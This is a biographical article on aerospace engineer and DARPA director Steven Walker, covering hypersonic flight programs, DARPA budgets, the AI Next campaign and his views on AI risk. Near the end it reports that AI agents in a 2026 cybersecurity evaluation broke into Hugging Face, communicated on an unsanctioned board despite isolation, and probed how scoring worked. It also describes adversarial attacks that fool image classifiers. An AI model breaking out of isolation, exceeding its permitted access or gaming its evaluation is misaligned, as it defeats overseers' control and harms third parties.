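# Steven H. Walker: aerospace engineer, DARPA director and Lockheed Martin technology chief

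## Education, Air Force research and hypersonic flight

Steven H. Walker is an American aerospace engineer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 2017 to 2020 and then became chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, the aerospace and arms company. He spent more than 30 years in US government research, where his main technical focus was hypersonic flight, which is faster than about five times the speed of sound (Mach 5).

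DARPA, founded in 1958, is the US defense agency for high-risk research. When it announced Walker's appointment as director (DARPA, 2017), it had a yearly budget of $2.89 billion and about 210 government employees, about half of them program managers. Companies, universities and public laboratories did its research under some 2,000 contracts, grants and other agreements.

Walker explained how DARPA's program managers work to the Defense Writers Group (2018), a forum for journalists who cover the military. DARPA hires them for terms that usually last three to five years, sends them out to talk to researchers, and then tells them "they don't have a job anymore". Because they leave so soon, they don't have to live with a failed gamble for 20 or 30 years in the same office, and each new arrival asks why things take as long as they do. A manager finds an idea, argues for it before the director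 and deputy director, and, if they agree, pays outside teams to pursue it. The agency can also stop its own programs, with little direction from the Pentagon. By 2017, Walker himself had spent an unusual 13 years at DARPA, most of them above the rank of program manager.

Walker grew up in Dayton, Ohio, near Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, and earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from the University of Notre Dame in 1987. The same year he became a research engineer in Dayton at what is now the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). During his ten years there, he earned a master's in mechanical engineering from the University of Dayton in 1991 and a doctorate in aerospace engineering from Notre Dame in 1997. These dates, and those of his posts up to 2010, come from his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Dr. Steven H. Walker*.

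At the laboratory, Walker worked on aircraft exhaust systems. He developed concepts for thrust vectoring, which steers an aircraft by turning its jet exhaust, and worked on fluidics, which controls one stream of gas with another instead of with moving parts. He also worked on aero-acoustics, the study of the noise that moving air makes, and developed methods for predicting noise in exhaust systems. In 1997 he moved to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in Virginia to manage its program in unsteady aerodynamics and hypersonics, the first time hypersonics appeared in his job title.

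In 2001 he became special assistant to the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering, and he was in the building during the September 11 attack. Many years later he told students at the University of Notre Dame that the experience drove him to put more of his effort into hypersonics. He had already managed hypersonic research for four years before the attack, but his account fits what he did next. From 2002 to 2006 he was a program manager in DARPA's Tactical Technology Office (TTO), which handles aircraft, missiles, ships, ground vehicles and space systems, and from 2006 to 2010 he was the office's deputy director.

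He then returned to the Air Force as Deputy Assistant Secretary for Science, Technology and Engineering. He prepared policy for a research program worth $2 billion a year and testified about it to Congress. He also had "functional management" of more than 14,000 scientists and engineers, meaning that he oversaw their profession across the service but did not direct their daily work. In August 2012 he went back to DARPA to head TTO, and that October he became the agency's deputy director.

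### How hypersonic vehicles fly

A boost-glide vehicle has no main engine, so a rocket accelerates it and releases it above most of the atmosphere. The vehicle falls back into thicker air, pulls up until its body generates lift, glides a long way while turning as needed, and then dives on its target.

Unlike a ballistic missile, such a weapon can change course after leaving the rocket, often on a flatter path. A defender would probably detect the launch but could not work out where the flight would end. The weapon is no faster than a ballistic missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

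Hypersonic weapons are faster than aircraft and ordinary cruise missiles. At 1.5 kilometers per second, roughly Mach 5, a vehicle covers 1,000 kilometers in about 11 minutes. At 250 meters per second, the same trip takes about 67 minutes. If the target is a truck-mounted missile launcher that drives off at 60 kilometers per hour as the weapon is fired, it can be 11 kilometers away when the faster weapon arrives and 67 kilometers away when the slower one does. The area where it could be hiding is therefore 36 times as large for the slower weapon.

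Another way to reach hypersonic speed is with a scramjet, an air-breathing engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. Unlike a rocket, it does not need to carry oxidizer, but it cannot start from rest. DARPA's *Falcon Hypersonic Technology Vehicle*, a set of program documents, details the launch sequence of the X-51A, an Air Force scramjet test vehicle. A B-52 bomber drops the vehicle at about 50,000 feet (15 kilometers). A solid rocket pushes it for about 30 seconds to about Mach 4.5 and falls away. The scramjet then ignites, a step program officials compared to lighting a match in a hurricane. It starts on ethylene, which ignites easily, and switches to jet fuel over about ten seconds. The jet fuel first runs through the engine's structure, which cools the metal and heats the fuel to the right temperature for burning.

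Walker gave the Defense Writers Group two reasons why both kinds of vehicle are hard to design on the ground. First, computer codes for airflow become, he said, "more guesses than actual reality" at these speeds. The air gets so hot that its molecules start to vibrate, split and react, and it passes the vehicle before those processes reach equilibrium. Friction is also high, and the flow may separate from the surface. Second, it is hard to match the velocity, temperature and Mach number all at once in a wind tunnel. Engineers can test components there, but in his view they must fly the whole vehicle to learn how it behaves.

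Walker was seeking money for flight tests when he said this, but his point about ground testing has independent support. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) cites a 2014 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. The study concluded that no US facility could reproduce the combined aerodynamic and heat loads on a full-scale vehicle above Mach 8 for the duration of a flight.

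### The Falcon program

According to official biographies, Walker "initiated" the $500 million Falcon program, a joint effort of DARPA and the Air Force that began in 2003. He was running it by 2004, when a DARPA fact sheet, *Falcon Technology Demonstration Program*, listed him as program manager and Major John Anttonen of the Air Force as his deputy.

Falcon had two aims. The first was a rocket that could put a satellite of about 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms) into low orbit for less than $5 million a launch. Nine companies drew up designs, and DARPA chose four to continue, including Lockheed Martin and the young SpaceX. The second aim was hypersonic flight. The long-term goal was an unmanned aircraft, for 2025 or later, that would take off from an ordinary runway with 12,000 pounds of payload and travel 9,000 nautical miles (16,700 kilometers) in under two hours, an average of more than 2.3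 kilometers per second. The purpose was to strike anywhere in the world from the United States without needing bases near the target.

DARPA planned a series of Hypersonic Technology Vehicles, all designed by Lockheed Martin. In *Hypersonic Force Application And Launch Technology Demonstration*, Partch, Walker and Qassim (2004) wrote that HTV-1 would fly with existing materials, HTV-2 would glide farther with a sharper shape and better heat shielding, and HTV-3 would be reusable. On their closing slide, they called thermal protection "the key technology".

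The Air Force expected HTV-1 to fly in 2007, but it became a ground-test article. When Walker described HTV-2 at a conference in Dayton in April 2008, DARPA planned to fly it in May and October 2009, according to FlightGlobal. The two flights took place in April 2010 and August 2011, on Minotaur IV rockets rather than a launcher from Falcon's own competition.

The first HTV-2 was supposed to glide for 30 minutes over the Pacific. It left California on April 22, 2010, and DARPA lost its signal about nine minutes into the mission, after collecting 139 seconds of aerodynamic data between Mach 22 and Mach 17. An independent review board traced the loss to a control problem. When the vehicle began to roll, it deflected its flaps to stop the motion, but the flaps also swung the nose to one side. The vehicle then slipped sideways through the air, which pushed it back into the roll. The flaps had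 to deflect further, until they could not produce enough force to stop it. The sideways swing was stronger than the models had predicted, and the flaps were too weak for the programmed angle of attack. DARPA moved the center of gravity, lowered the angle of attack and used small thrusters to help the flaps.

The repair worked, and on August 11, 2011, the second vehicle flew under stable control at up to Mach 20 for nearly three minutes. Engineers had expected its skin to wear away gradually, but larger pieces than they had allowed for then peeled off, and the gaps created shock waves that rolled the vehicle abruptly. It righted itself several times, although the first disturbances were more than 100 times what the designers had planned for. About nine minutes into the flight, the safety system brought it down into the ocean. Thermal protection, the key technology of the 2004 briefing, had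 failed in a way that models and ground tests had not predicted. "Only actual flight data could have revealed this to us," said Major Chris Schulz, by then the program manager, in DARPA's release on the findings.

DARPA presented both flights as advances in knowledge, which is fair but incomplete. Richard Hallion, a former chief historian of the Air Force, was harsher after the first flight, telling The Washington Times (2010) that its end raised "serious questions about how well DARPA conceived and executed the project". The two judgments are compatible. The flights support Walker's argument that one has to fly, but a program that can afford only two flights, sixteen months apart, produces knowledge slowly. Walker later said he turned to vehicles dropped from aircraft because of the cost of testing on big ballistic rockets. His part in the flights was indirect. Lockheed Martin built the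 HTV-2, Schulz managed the second flight and its review, and Walker was already listed in his Air Force post in the month of the first flight.

The reusable HTV-3 grew into a more ambitious project, Blackswift, an unmanned aircraft about the size of an F-16 fighter that was to take off from a runway, cruise at Mach 6, land, and fly again after refueling. It needed an engine that combined a turbine for low speeds and a scramjet for high speeds, with no gap between their speed ranges. Defense Industry Daily's *Hypersonic Rocket-Plane Program Inches Along, Stalls, To Restart* quotes Walker as saying in 2006 that the scramjet would take over somewhere between Mach 2 and Mach 4, but that no turbine yet worked at Mach 4 and scramjets were still immature.

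For fiscal 2009, DARPA requested $70 million from Congress and the Air Force requested $50 million. Congress doubted that the aircraft was feasible or useful and approved only $10 million of the $120 million. DARPA cancelled Blackswift in October 2008, four years before its planned first flight. Walker, whom the press still called its program manager, said in *DARPA Cancels Hypersonic Blackswift* (2008) that the country would need "something very much like it" before it could have an operational hypersonic airplane. He also told FlightGlobal that good ideas tend to come back, and that he hoped the United States would be the first to carry this one out.

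Ten years later, as director, Walker told the Defense Writers Group that DARPA and NASA were developing the engine he would have used in Blackswift (the transcript has "Blacksmith"), called the Advanced Full Range Engine. By then the plan was to use an off-the-shelf turbine up to about Mach 2 and start the scramjet at that speed, which removed the need for a Mach 4 turbine. He expected a ground test in 2019 or 2020, but the program did not include a flight.

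### From test vehicles to weapons

While Falcon tested hypersonic gliding, the X-51A tested a scramjet. AFRL managed the $300 million X-51A program with DARPA as a partner, Boeing designed and assembled the vehicles, and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne built the engine. Walker's official biographies do not mention the program. On the first flight, in May 2010, the vehicle flew for nearly 200 seconds and reached about Mach 5 before it lost thrust and then its data link, and controllers destroyed it. The second vehicle's engine ignited on ethylene but failed during the switch to jet fuel, when the flow into its inlet collapsed. The third vehicle, in August 2012, lost control because of a faulty fin before its scramjet could ignite. The fourth, on May 1, 2013, burned all its fuel, reached Mach 5.1 and covered more than 230 nautical miles (426 kilometers) in just over six minutes. Only one of the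 four flights fully succeeded, but the best earlier scramjet flight, by NASA's X-43 in 2004, had lasted about 12 seconds and used hydrogen, a much less practical fuel.

Two weapon programs grew out of this work, both begun around the time Walker returned to DARPA in 2012. Tactical Boost Glide (TBG) adapted the idea of a global-range glider to a regional weapon that existing aircraft could carry. The Hypersonic Air-breathing Weapon Concept (HAWC) was a scramjet cruise missile. DARPA ran both with the Air Force. Walker told the Defense Writers Group (2019) that paying for two different designs was "intended redundancy", since materials and engines that survive 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,650 Celsius) are hard to make and either approach might fail. He also said that both programs, unlike the X-51, had addressed a weapon's effectiveness and affordability from the start.

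In the spring of 2017, when Walker was acting director, DARPA showed the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, a comparison of American and rival hypersonic work and argued for a National Hypersonics Initiative. By Walker's account, it got part of what it wanted. The new money paid for more flight tests, especially of TBG, and helped the Air Force start a follow-on to it, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW). Some went to Operational Fires (OpFires), in which DARPA and the Army split the cost of putting a TBG glider on a new ground-launched booster. None went to test facilities, although most of DARPA's hypersonic programs depended on a single one, at Langley in Virginia, which was running around the clock. China was building two or three times as many facilities as the United States had.

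In March 2018, Walker told reporters, "We're going to start flying these systems in 2019," and promised "lots of flight tests". In May 2019 he still hoped to fly both TBG and HAWC by the end of the year, though he called the schedule "sporty" and acknowledged that the flights might slip into early 2020.

The delay was longer than that. TBG had still not flown when Aviation Week published *U.S. Hypersonic Programs Hit First Bumps On Path To Weaponization* in 2020. Trimble reported in *Hypersonic ARRW Missile Facing Year-Long Delay, GAO Says* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put the setback at nearly a year and expected a similar delay to ARRW. Mark Lewis, a Pentagon research director, attributed part of the trouble to the Pentagon's decision to turn both DARPA programs into weapons fit for production. DARPA eventually tested TBG in secret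 and declined to give details, but the headline of Trimble's *Design Fix Required After DARPA Secretly Tested Hypersonic TBG* suggests that the test exposed a fault. HAWC made its first successful free flight in September 2021 and succeeded again in March 2022, July 2022 and January 2023. OpFires first flew in July 2022.

Walker had left government by the time of these flights, and the missiles were the work of contractors and the program managers who followed him. Still, his forecasts for HAWC were more than a year too early, and the HTV-2 flights had also slipped, by 11 and 22 months. In December 2019, the month by which he had hoped to see both American weapons fly, the Russian military announced that it had activated two missiles carrying its Avangard glider. This fits his remark earlier that year that the United States had led in the technology while its rivals turned it into weapons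 faster. The comparison somewhat overstates Russia's achievement, because Avangard carries a nuclear warhead and American gliders do not. One expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service estimates that a nuclear glider could be 10 or even 100 times less accurate and still be effective.

OpFires ended in fiscal 2022, and by 2026 DARPA listed TBG and MoHAWC, a successor to HAWC, as completed. Technology from the DARPA programs has passed to two Air Force missiles, the ARRW glider and the scramjet-powered Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM). ARRW failed three tests in a row, succeeded in three during 2022, and failed again in March 2023. The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, then said the service was "more committed" to HACM. The Air Force flew ARRW's last test in March 2024 and would not discuss the result, but a year later it asked for money to buy the missile. The budget request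 for fiscal 2027 includes $798 million for ARRW and $1.2 billion for HACM, which enters its first year of procurement, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*. The Air Force no longer publishes how many of either missile it plans to buy.

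## Deputy director and director of DARPA, 2012–2020

After two months as head of TTO, Walker became deputy to DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, in October 2012. She left in January 2017, and he ran DARPA as acting director until November, when the Pentagon made him the agency's 21st director. He announced his resignation on December 17, 2019, and his last day was January 10, 2020, according to SpaceNews.

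Walker's own role in the deputy years is hard to determine. When DARPA announced his promotion to director, it described the Falcon program and his Air Force posts in some detail but gave only the starting date of his time as deputy. The deputy had a say in which programs went ahead, but his official biographies do not show which ideas he backed or rejected. When he spoke about those years, he usually said "we". For example, he told the Defense Writers Group in 2018 that four or five years earlier DARPA had warned leaders up to the White House that space was becoming contested.

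Over a couple of years, Walker himself met officials from South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany to explain how DARPA works, because they were considering similar agencies. He also traveled to Ukraine, after which DARPA started several projects there, "mostly in the information space". A year later he described the projects as technical discussions that had all finished.

As acting director, Walker listed many recent DARPA successes in his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Defense Innovation and Research* (2017). They included an anti-ship missile close to deployment, a 132-foot ship that navigates without a crew, and a network of 1,000 portable radiation detectors. He said these were "the result of work initiated by my predecessors". He also described four long-term ideas that DARPA had not yet approved or funded: linking satellites and aircraft to support ground troops,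 equipping small units to fight in very large cities, rethinking cyber defense, and building a sensor network to detect chemical, biological and radiological weapons. He later included much of this in his priorities as director.

### Priorities and budgets

Walker's first priority was to defend the United States against existential threats, including biological and cyber attacks. The second was to deter or defeat powerful rivals such as China and Russia. The third was counterinsurgency and counterterrorism, which he called "stabilization". The fourth, "foundations", was to follow where technology was going and develop it for national security. DARPA published the same four priorities in a 2019 framework, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

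Program managers still came up with the ideas, so these priorities did not work like orders, but some programs fit one priority closely. Under the third, DARPA ran the Subterranean Challenge, a contest to explore tunnels, caves and underground city structures without sending people in. Under the second, it started Assault Breaker II, named after a 1970s program to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe without nuclear weapons. The new program focused first on the Pacific. DARPA brought all the military services into its building to work out how their sensors, communications and command systems could operate together in real time, first in simulation and then in experiments.

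DARPA's budget rose from $2.89 billion in fiscal 2017, when Walker took over, to about $3.07 billion in fiscal 2018, based on the increase reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018). The Association of American Universities' *Defense FY20 Funding Table* (2019) lists $3.43 billion for fiscal 2019 and $3.46 billion for fiscal 2020, which was $98 million less than the administration had requested. From fiscal 2017 to 2020, the budget grew by about a fifth before adjusting for inflation, with nearly all of the growth in the first two years. Even so, DARPA received only 3.6 percent of the Pentagon's spending on research, development and testing in fiscal 2019, down from 6.4 percent in fiscal 1996.

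Basic research funding stayed at a little under $500 million in fiscal 2019 while the rest of DARPA's budget grew, although "foundations" was one of the four priorities. Basic research made up 14 percent of the agency's funding that year, and the Congressional Research Service calculated that this share was a tenth smaller than the year before.

### Electronics, satellites and biology

DARPA started the Electronics Resurgence Initiative in 2017, partly in response to China's effort to manufacture chips domestically. Walker had seen a figure of $150 billion for the Chinese investment. DARPA could not match that, so it looked for ways to skip a generation of chip technology. One was to build chips in three dimensions instead of on flat silicon, which fits more capability into a chip of the same size.

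Walker also wanted companies such as Intel and Qualcomm to work with weapons manufacturers. He told the Defense Writers Group in 2019 that the reason was electronic warfare. Forces used to prepare a fixed response to each known enemy signal, but now both sides can change frequencies in real time. Radars need the latest commercial chips to keep up.

In March 2018, he expected the initiative to receive $150 million for fiscal 2019 on top of existing programs worth about the same. Congress added $30 million for it that year, according to DARPA's budget document *Electronics Technology* (2019). In the slide presentation *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), Peter Highnam, Walker's deputy from early 2018, put the whole initiative at $1.5 billion, equivalent to $300 million a year for five years.

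Blackjack was a plan for 20 small satellites in low orbit. The military relied on a few large satellites about 22,000 miles (36,000 kilometers) up, which were expensive and took years to build. Companies were about to mass-produce small satellites for their own networks, and DARPA wanted to put military sensors and radios on the same kind of satellite body. Each satellite would last two or three years before a replacement went up. An enemy would have to destroy many of them to do much damage. A system called Pit Boss would use a form of AI to direct the sensing and rearrange the constellation in real time.

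DARPA was to launch the first two satellites and the Air Force the other 18. Walker, who left DARPA in 2020, thought the first two might fly in 2021 and all 20 might be in orbit in 2022. The Pentagon's new Space Development Agency hoped to build a larger operational network based on the same idea.

Other space projects ran into trouble sooner. SSL, which was to supply the spacecraft for a satellite-repair robot, pulled out for financial reasons, and DARPA had to look for a new partner. The Launch Challenge, a contest for launching satellites at short notice, closed in March 2020 without a winner. Of the three companies that qualified for the final, only Astra competed, and it called off its launch because of a guidance fault.

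DARPA opened its Biological Technologies Office in 2014, while Walker was deputy director. As director, he asked the office's leaders to think about how to detect and prevent a biological attack on the United States. Safe Genes, a program from this period, studied how gene editing works and how to block or reverse edits released by accident or on purpose. Another program, P3, aimed to protect a large part of the population from a new disease within 60 days. Doctors would give people DNA or RNA that makes their bodies produce antibodies temporarily, rather than wait a year or more for a vaccine.

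Walker described P3 in March 2018, two years before the COVID-19 pandemic. DARPA later received a Pentagon award for its work against COVID-19, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville, but the award honored the whole agency and doesn't show how well P3 worked. The older work on artificial limbs produced a more direct result. By May 2019, several patients had used an arm connected to their nerves to feel what they were holding, and four were about to take one home for a year's trial.

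### AI Next and the three waves

Walker announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, at a symposium for DARPA's 60th anniversary. The "campaign" gave many separate programs a shared name and spending plan, and DARPA explained it by dividing the history of AI into three waves. Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had described the three waves eight months before Walker was appointed director.

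In the first wave, from the 1960s, people wrote down expert knowledge as rules for a computer to follow. Tax software still works this way. These systems work poorly in natural surroundings, where nobody can write a rule for everything. When DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for self-driving cars in 2004, no car got further than eight miles, and the cars' vision systems struggled to tell a shadow from a rock.

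Second-wave systems, from the 1990s on, learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They recognize images and speech well, but people have to collect and label the data. In 2018, these systems could not explain their answers or adapt when conditions changed. Defense One (2018) gave the example of an algorithm that could name a dog's breed but could not tell whether the dog needed food and water to survive.

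For the third wave, DARPA hoped to build systems that would detect when a situation was new, adapt to it and explain themselves, so that people could treat them as partners instead of tools. Highnam summed up the waves as "describe, recognize and explain", and admitted in 2019 that DARPA did not yet know what the third would look like.

DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* lists five areas of work:

- **New capabilities** meant applying existing AI to military problems and to Pentagon paperwork. DARPA hoped to cut the vetting for a security clearance to a week and the approval of new software to a day.
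- **Robust AI** was research into how and why AI systems fail, which DARPA admitted it understood poorly.
- **Adversarial AI** dealt with deliberate attacks, such as corrupted training data or small changes to an input that would never fool a person.
- **High-performance AI** was about using less power and less labeled data. DARPA had already shown analog hardware that ran AI algorithms 1,000 times faster than the best digital processors, with 1,000 times the power efficiency.
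- **Next-generation AI** covered explanation and common sense, the core of the third wave.

DARPA tried to turn the last of these into research with Machine Common Sense, which began in October 2018. One group of teams would build models that learn from experience about objects, places and other agents, as infants do. DARPA would test these models against milestones from developmental psychology, such as whether they correctly predict what happens next. Another group would build a store of everyday knowledge from the web, to be tested on a benchmark based on what an average adult knows.

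Walker ended his speech by crediting Highnam with leading the AI Next effort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018). When DARPA (2018) announced Highnam's appointment, it listed AI first among the fields it expected him to advance. Highnam testified to the Senate about the campaign in March 2019, and when a reporter asked about it that May, Walker replied, "I'll let Peter do this one." But in the Hertz Foundation's *5 Questions for DARPA Director Steve Walker* (2019), Walker said he had "steered" DARPA's AI investments toward systems that people could trust and that would keep working when conditions changed. The evidence suggests that Walker approved and announced the campaign, Highnam led it, and program managers designed the research.

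### What the $2 billion paid for

In its press release, DARPA (2018) promised "more than $2 billion" over several years for "new and existing programs". In his speech the same day, Walker called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" covering all of DARPA's AI investments. The Washington Post article *Defense Department pledges billions toward artificial intelligence research* (Harwell, 2018) reported up to $2 billion for new programs.

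Walker's figure is close enough to the one in the press release that both could refer to the same plan. Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year, or nearly 12 percent of DARPA's budget in fiscal 2019 or 2020. DARPA requested $409 million for AI research for fiscal 2020, according to Inside Defense. Five years at that level would total $2.05 billion, and slightly lower spending in the first year or two would bring that under $2 billion.

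The Post was wrong about the new programs. In his Senate testimony, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), Highnam called AI Next "simply a continuing part" of DARPA's historic investment in AI. Of the three programs he described in detail, Explainable AI and Lifelong Learning Machines were running before the announcement, and only Machine Common Sense began after it.

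The new money for AI research was far less than $400 million a year. Congress added $25 million in fiscal 2019, according to DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019). The 2020 request included a $65 million increase for DARPA's main group of AI programs, and the White House proposed another $50 million for fiscal 2021, which would bring AI research to $459 million.

Much of the funding was already in place, which weakens some of the praise the announcement received at the time. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Harwell that the announcement was "a massive deal" and the first sign that the country was giving advanced AI the funding it needed. The timing also drew attention, because three months earlier Google had decided, after employee protests, not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze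 drone footage for the Pentagon.

The newest part of the campaign was AI Exploration, a research funding program that DARPA launched in July 2018. The agency posts a topic, chooses teams and starts work within about 90 days. Each award gives a team up to $1 million and about 18 months to find out whether an idea is feasible. DARPA can move this fast because Congress lets it use "other transactions", agreements that do not have to follow the government's usual procurement rules. Highnam pointed out that even a student on a one- or two-year degree could take part in a proposal and get the money in time to do the work.

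By May 2019, DARPA had made about $50 million of these awards, or at least 50 awards if none exceeded the limit. The topics included building physics into AI systems and electrodes that recalibrate themselves as scar tissue forms around them. DARPA had also started ten larger AI programs since the announcement. These figures suggest that the agency moved quickly, but they don't measure whether the ideas worked.

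### Results and successors

Walker led DARPA for the first 16 months of AI Next. Highnam then served as acting director until September 2020, when Victoria Coleman took over. (The DARPA (2020) announcement dates Walker's departure to January 2019, a year too early.) DARPA now lists AI Next as complete. The agency reports in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* that it invested more than $2 billion through the campaign, which would fulfill its funding promise.

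*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is a candid account of what one team in the Explainable AI program learned. The team worked partly with agents that learn by trial and reward. Many agents that seemed to perform very well were extremely brittle, and the team could not explain their behavior in a useful way. Models of cause and effect gave richer explanations, but it was not always clear how to present them. People in the team's studies also formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked and often kept them. These findings are useful, and some cast doubt on the plan to build trust through explanation, but they come from only one team in one program.

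AI has also spread through the agency. In 2019 about a third of DARPA's 250 programs were developing AI, making it more robust or applying it aggressively. A few years later, the agency estimated that roughly 70 percent of its programs benefited from AI. AI Next is responsible for only part of the increase, because the later figure uses a looser definition and AI was spreading everywhere in those years.

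Its successor, AI Forward, focused on making AI trustworthy and began with two workshops for about 200 people in the summer of 2023. It continued to fund new ideas through AI Exploration. In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced another program in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Universities will lead the research, with access to the models and computing power of leading AI companies.

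By then, DARPA's 2018 forecast of a third wave looked doubtful. The agency had expected the next great advance to come from beyond second-wave machine learning, but companies achieved the "breathtaking pace" of commercial AI described in AI Forge largely with much bigger machine-learning models. The weaknesses that DARPA identified in 2018 are still relevant, however. AI Forge lists 15 research challenges on understanding what AI systems do, keeping them under control and protecting them from attack, and DARPA plans to revisit the list every six months.

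## What Walker has said about AI and its risks

Between 2017 and 2019, Walker spoke about AI to Congress, reporters and a Harvard audience. He was speaking as head of DARPA, which was funding AI research, and there was much he could not discuss. When reporters asked about space in March 2018, for example, he said he wished he could tell them everything DARPA did there. His public statements may leave out things he knew or privately believed.

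### Brittle, opaque and easily tricked

Walker complained most often about machine learning. In *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (2017), his written testimony for the Senate on May 3, he wrote that autonomous systems could not explain their "sometimes surprising or even flat-out counterproductive decisions". He argued that people have trouble programming the correction when they do not know why a system went wrong.

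Six weeks later, he told a cyber-defense conference in Baltimore that much of AI was a "black box". A neural network, a program that learns from examples, takes in data and gives an answer that is right 90 percent of the time, but in the last 10 percent "sometimes it really screws up", according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017). The 90 percent was a round number used for illustration, not a test result. A user who sees only an answer and a probability may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. DARPA had therefore brought psychologists into its Explainable AI program to learn what people need to know about a machine's reasoning before they are comfortable working with it.

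On March 1, 2018, Walker told the Defense Writers Group that machine-learning systems were "very brittle". He said they probably recognized images better than people did but tended to fail when the data changed. From the first research he had seen, he added, "it doesn't take a lot to trick an AI system".

Walker's deputy, Highnam, showed senators two examples of this in March 2019. In one, researchers had laid a pattern of digital noise over a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked almost the same to a person, but a highly trained system identified the animal as a gibbon with high certainty. In the other, a small sticker on a stop sign made a system classify it as a speed limit sign, which could be dangerous if the system were driving a car. Cronk, in *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, a Pentagon news story, names Walker as DARPA's witness that day,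 but the official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), shows that it was Highnam.

Prabhakar, Walker's predecessor at DARPA, had said much the same in 2016 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She showed a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush, which a machine had identified as a baseball bat. The best systems made fewer errors than people, she said, but "they're wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". She also thought that films and popular products had given people a false impression that AI was exploding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence*. Her example was an ordinary mistake, whereas Walker in 2018 put more weight on changing conditions and on people trying to fool the system, both of which a military has to expect.

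Neither director concluded that the military should wait to use AI, and DARPA was already using machine learning in electronic warfare, where people have less of an advantage. Breaking Defense's *Jammers Not Terminators* (2016) explains that humans have a head start of about 530 million years in visual perception but no natural ability to perceive radio waves. Walker's 2017 testimony describes a system for aircraft that senses an unfamiliar radar, learns in real time what the radar is doing and immediately generates a signal to jam it. Despite what he said about brittleness, Walker was willing to let this system act alone. The Navy was testing the technology on its F/A-18 fighters.

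His account of machine learning only partly fits the AI of 2026. Models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous theorems. They do far more than recognize patterns like those in their training data, but they are still unreliable in unexpected ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to get every repeated try and close variant of a question right. Visual perception, the weakness in Prabhakar's example, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its makers started from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. Even so, Walker's warning still applies to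 soldiers, who need the machines they rely on to be right consistently.

### General AI and what kept him awake

At a Washington Post summit on defense technology on December 6, 2018, Walker said that general AI, meaning a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, was a long way off and that its dangers did not keep him up at night. DVIDS, the military's video service, lists a recording of the event as *Defense Leaders Speak at 'Transformers: Defense' Summit* (2018).

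In 2017, an audience member at Harvard asked Walker about technology falling into the wrong hands, and he replied that the thought of "some man-made pathogen that we don't have resistance to" kept him awake. The Harvard Gazette's *Robots, exoskeletons, and invisible planes* also records his worry that research on the brain could lead to "things that can make us less human". Both fears are about what people might do with biology, and neither requires a machine with its own aims.

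In his 2017 testimony, Walker expected AI to produce "stunning new capabilities" within a few years. He also expected adversaries to use it to create sophisticated threats. He said the United States would have a responsibility to keep "adequate technical and policy controls" over its own use of AI, but did not say what those controls should be. In *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (2018), written for a House subcommittee, he praised DARPA for "deftly separating science from science fiction" in AI. He also said the agency was working to make AI systems robust because society was building them into critical systems.

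Jason Matheny then ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. That spring, he too dismissed the vengeful machine of the *Terminator* films. But he considered badly designed programs a bigger existential threat, and compared them to Flubber, the bouncing goo of a children's film, according to Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn't Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Matheny thought engineering failures could be catastrophic, while Walker discussed them mostly as a reason why soldiers would not trust AI.

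Walker also expected less trouble from software than from robots. In March 2018, he distinguished "autonomy at rest", which helps people make decisions faster, from "autonomy in motion", which moves through the physical world. His example of autonomy at rest was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 DARPA contest in which competing systems searched software for vulnerabilities, repaired them, and attacked the same kinds of flaws in their opponents' code. "I think all that is good," he said, but he called autonomy in motion "a little trickier".

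By 2026, software agents had caused serious trouble without physical bodies. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

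Walker gave no date for general AI, and people disagree about what would count as general AI, so nobody can call his forecast simply right or wrong. But models that can work alone for the equivalent of a day and prove major theorems have come much closer to it in eight years than "a long way off" suggests. The Hugging Face attack counts against his other remark, because it was the kind of failure that Matheny worried about and did not require a humanlike mind. It also shows why Walker's 2017 point about technical controls was important, though he did not develop it.

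### The lethal decision

Walker was firmest about the use of deadly force. "We're very clear that the lethality decision should always be made by a human," he said at Harvard in 2017. In his view, AI could help people make that decision more quickly and effectively.

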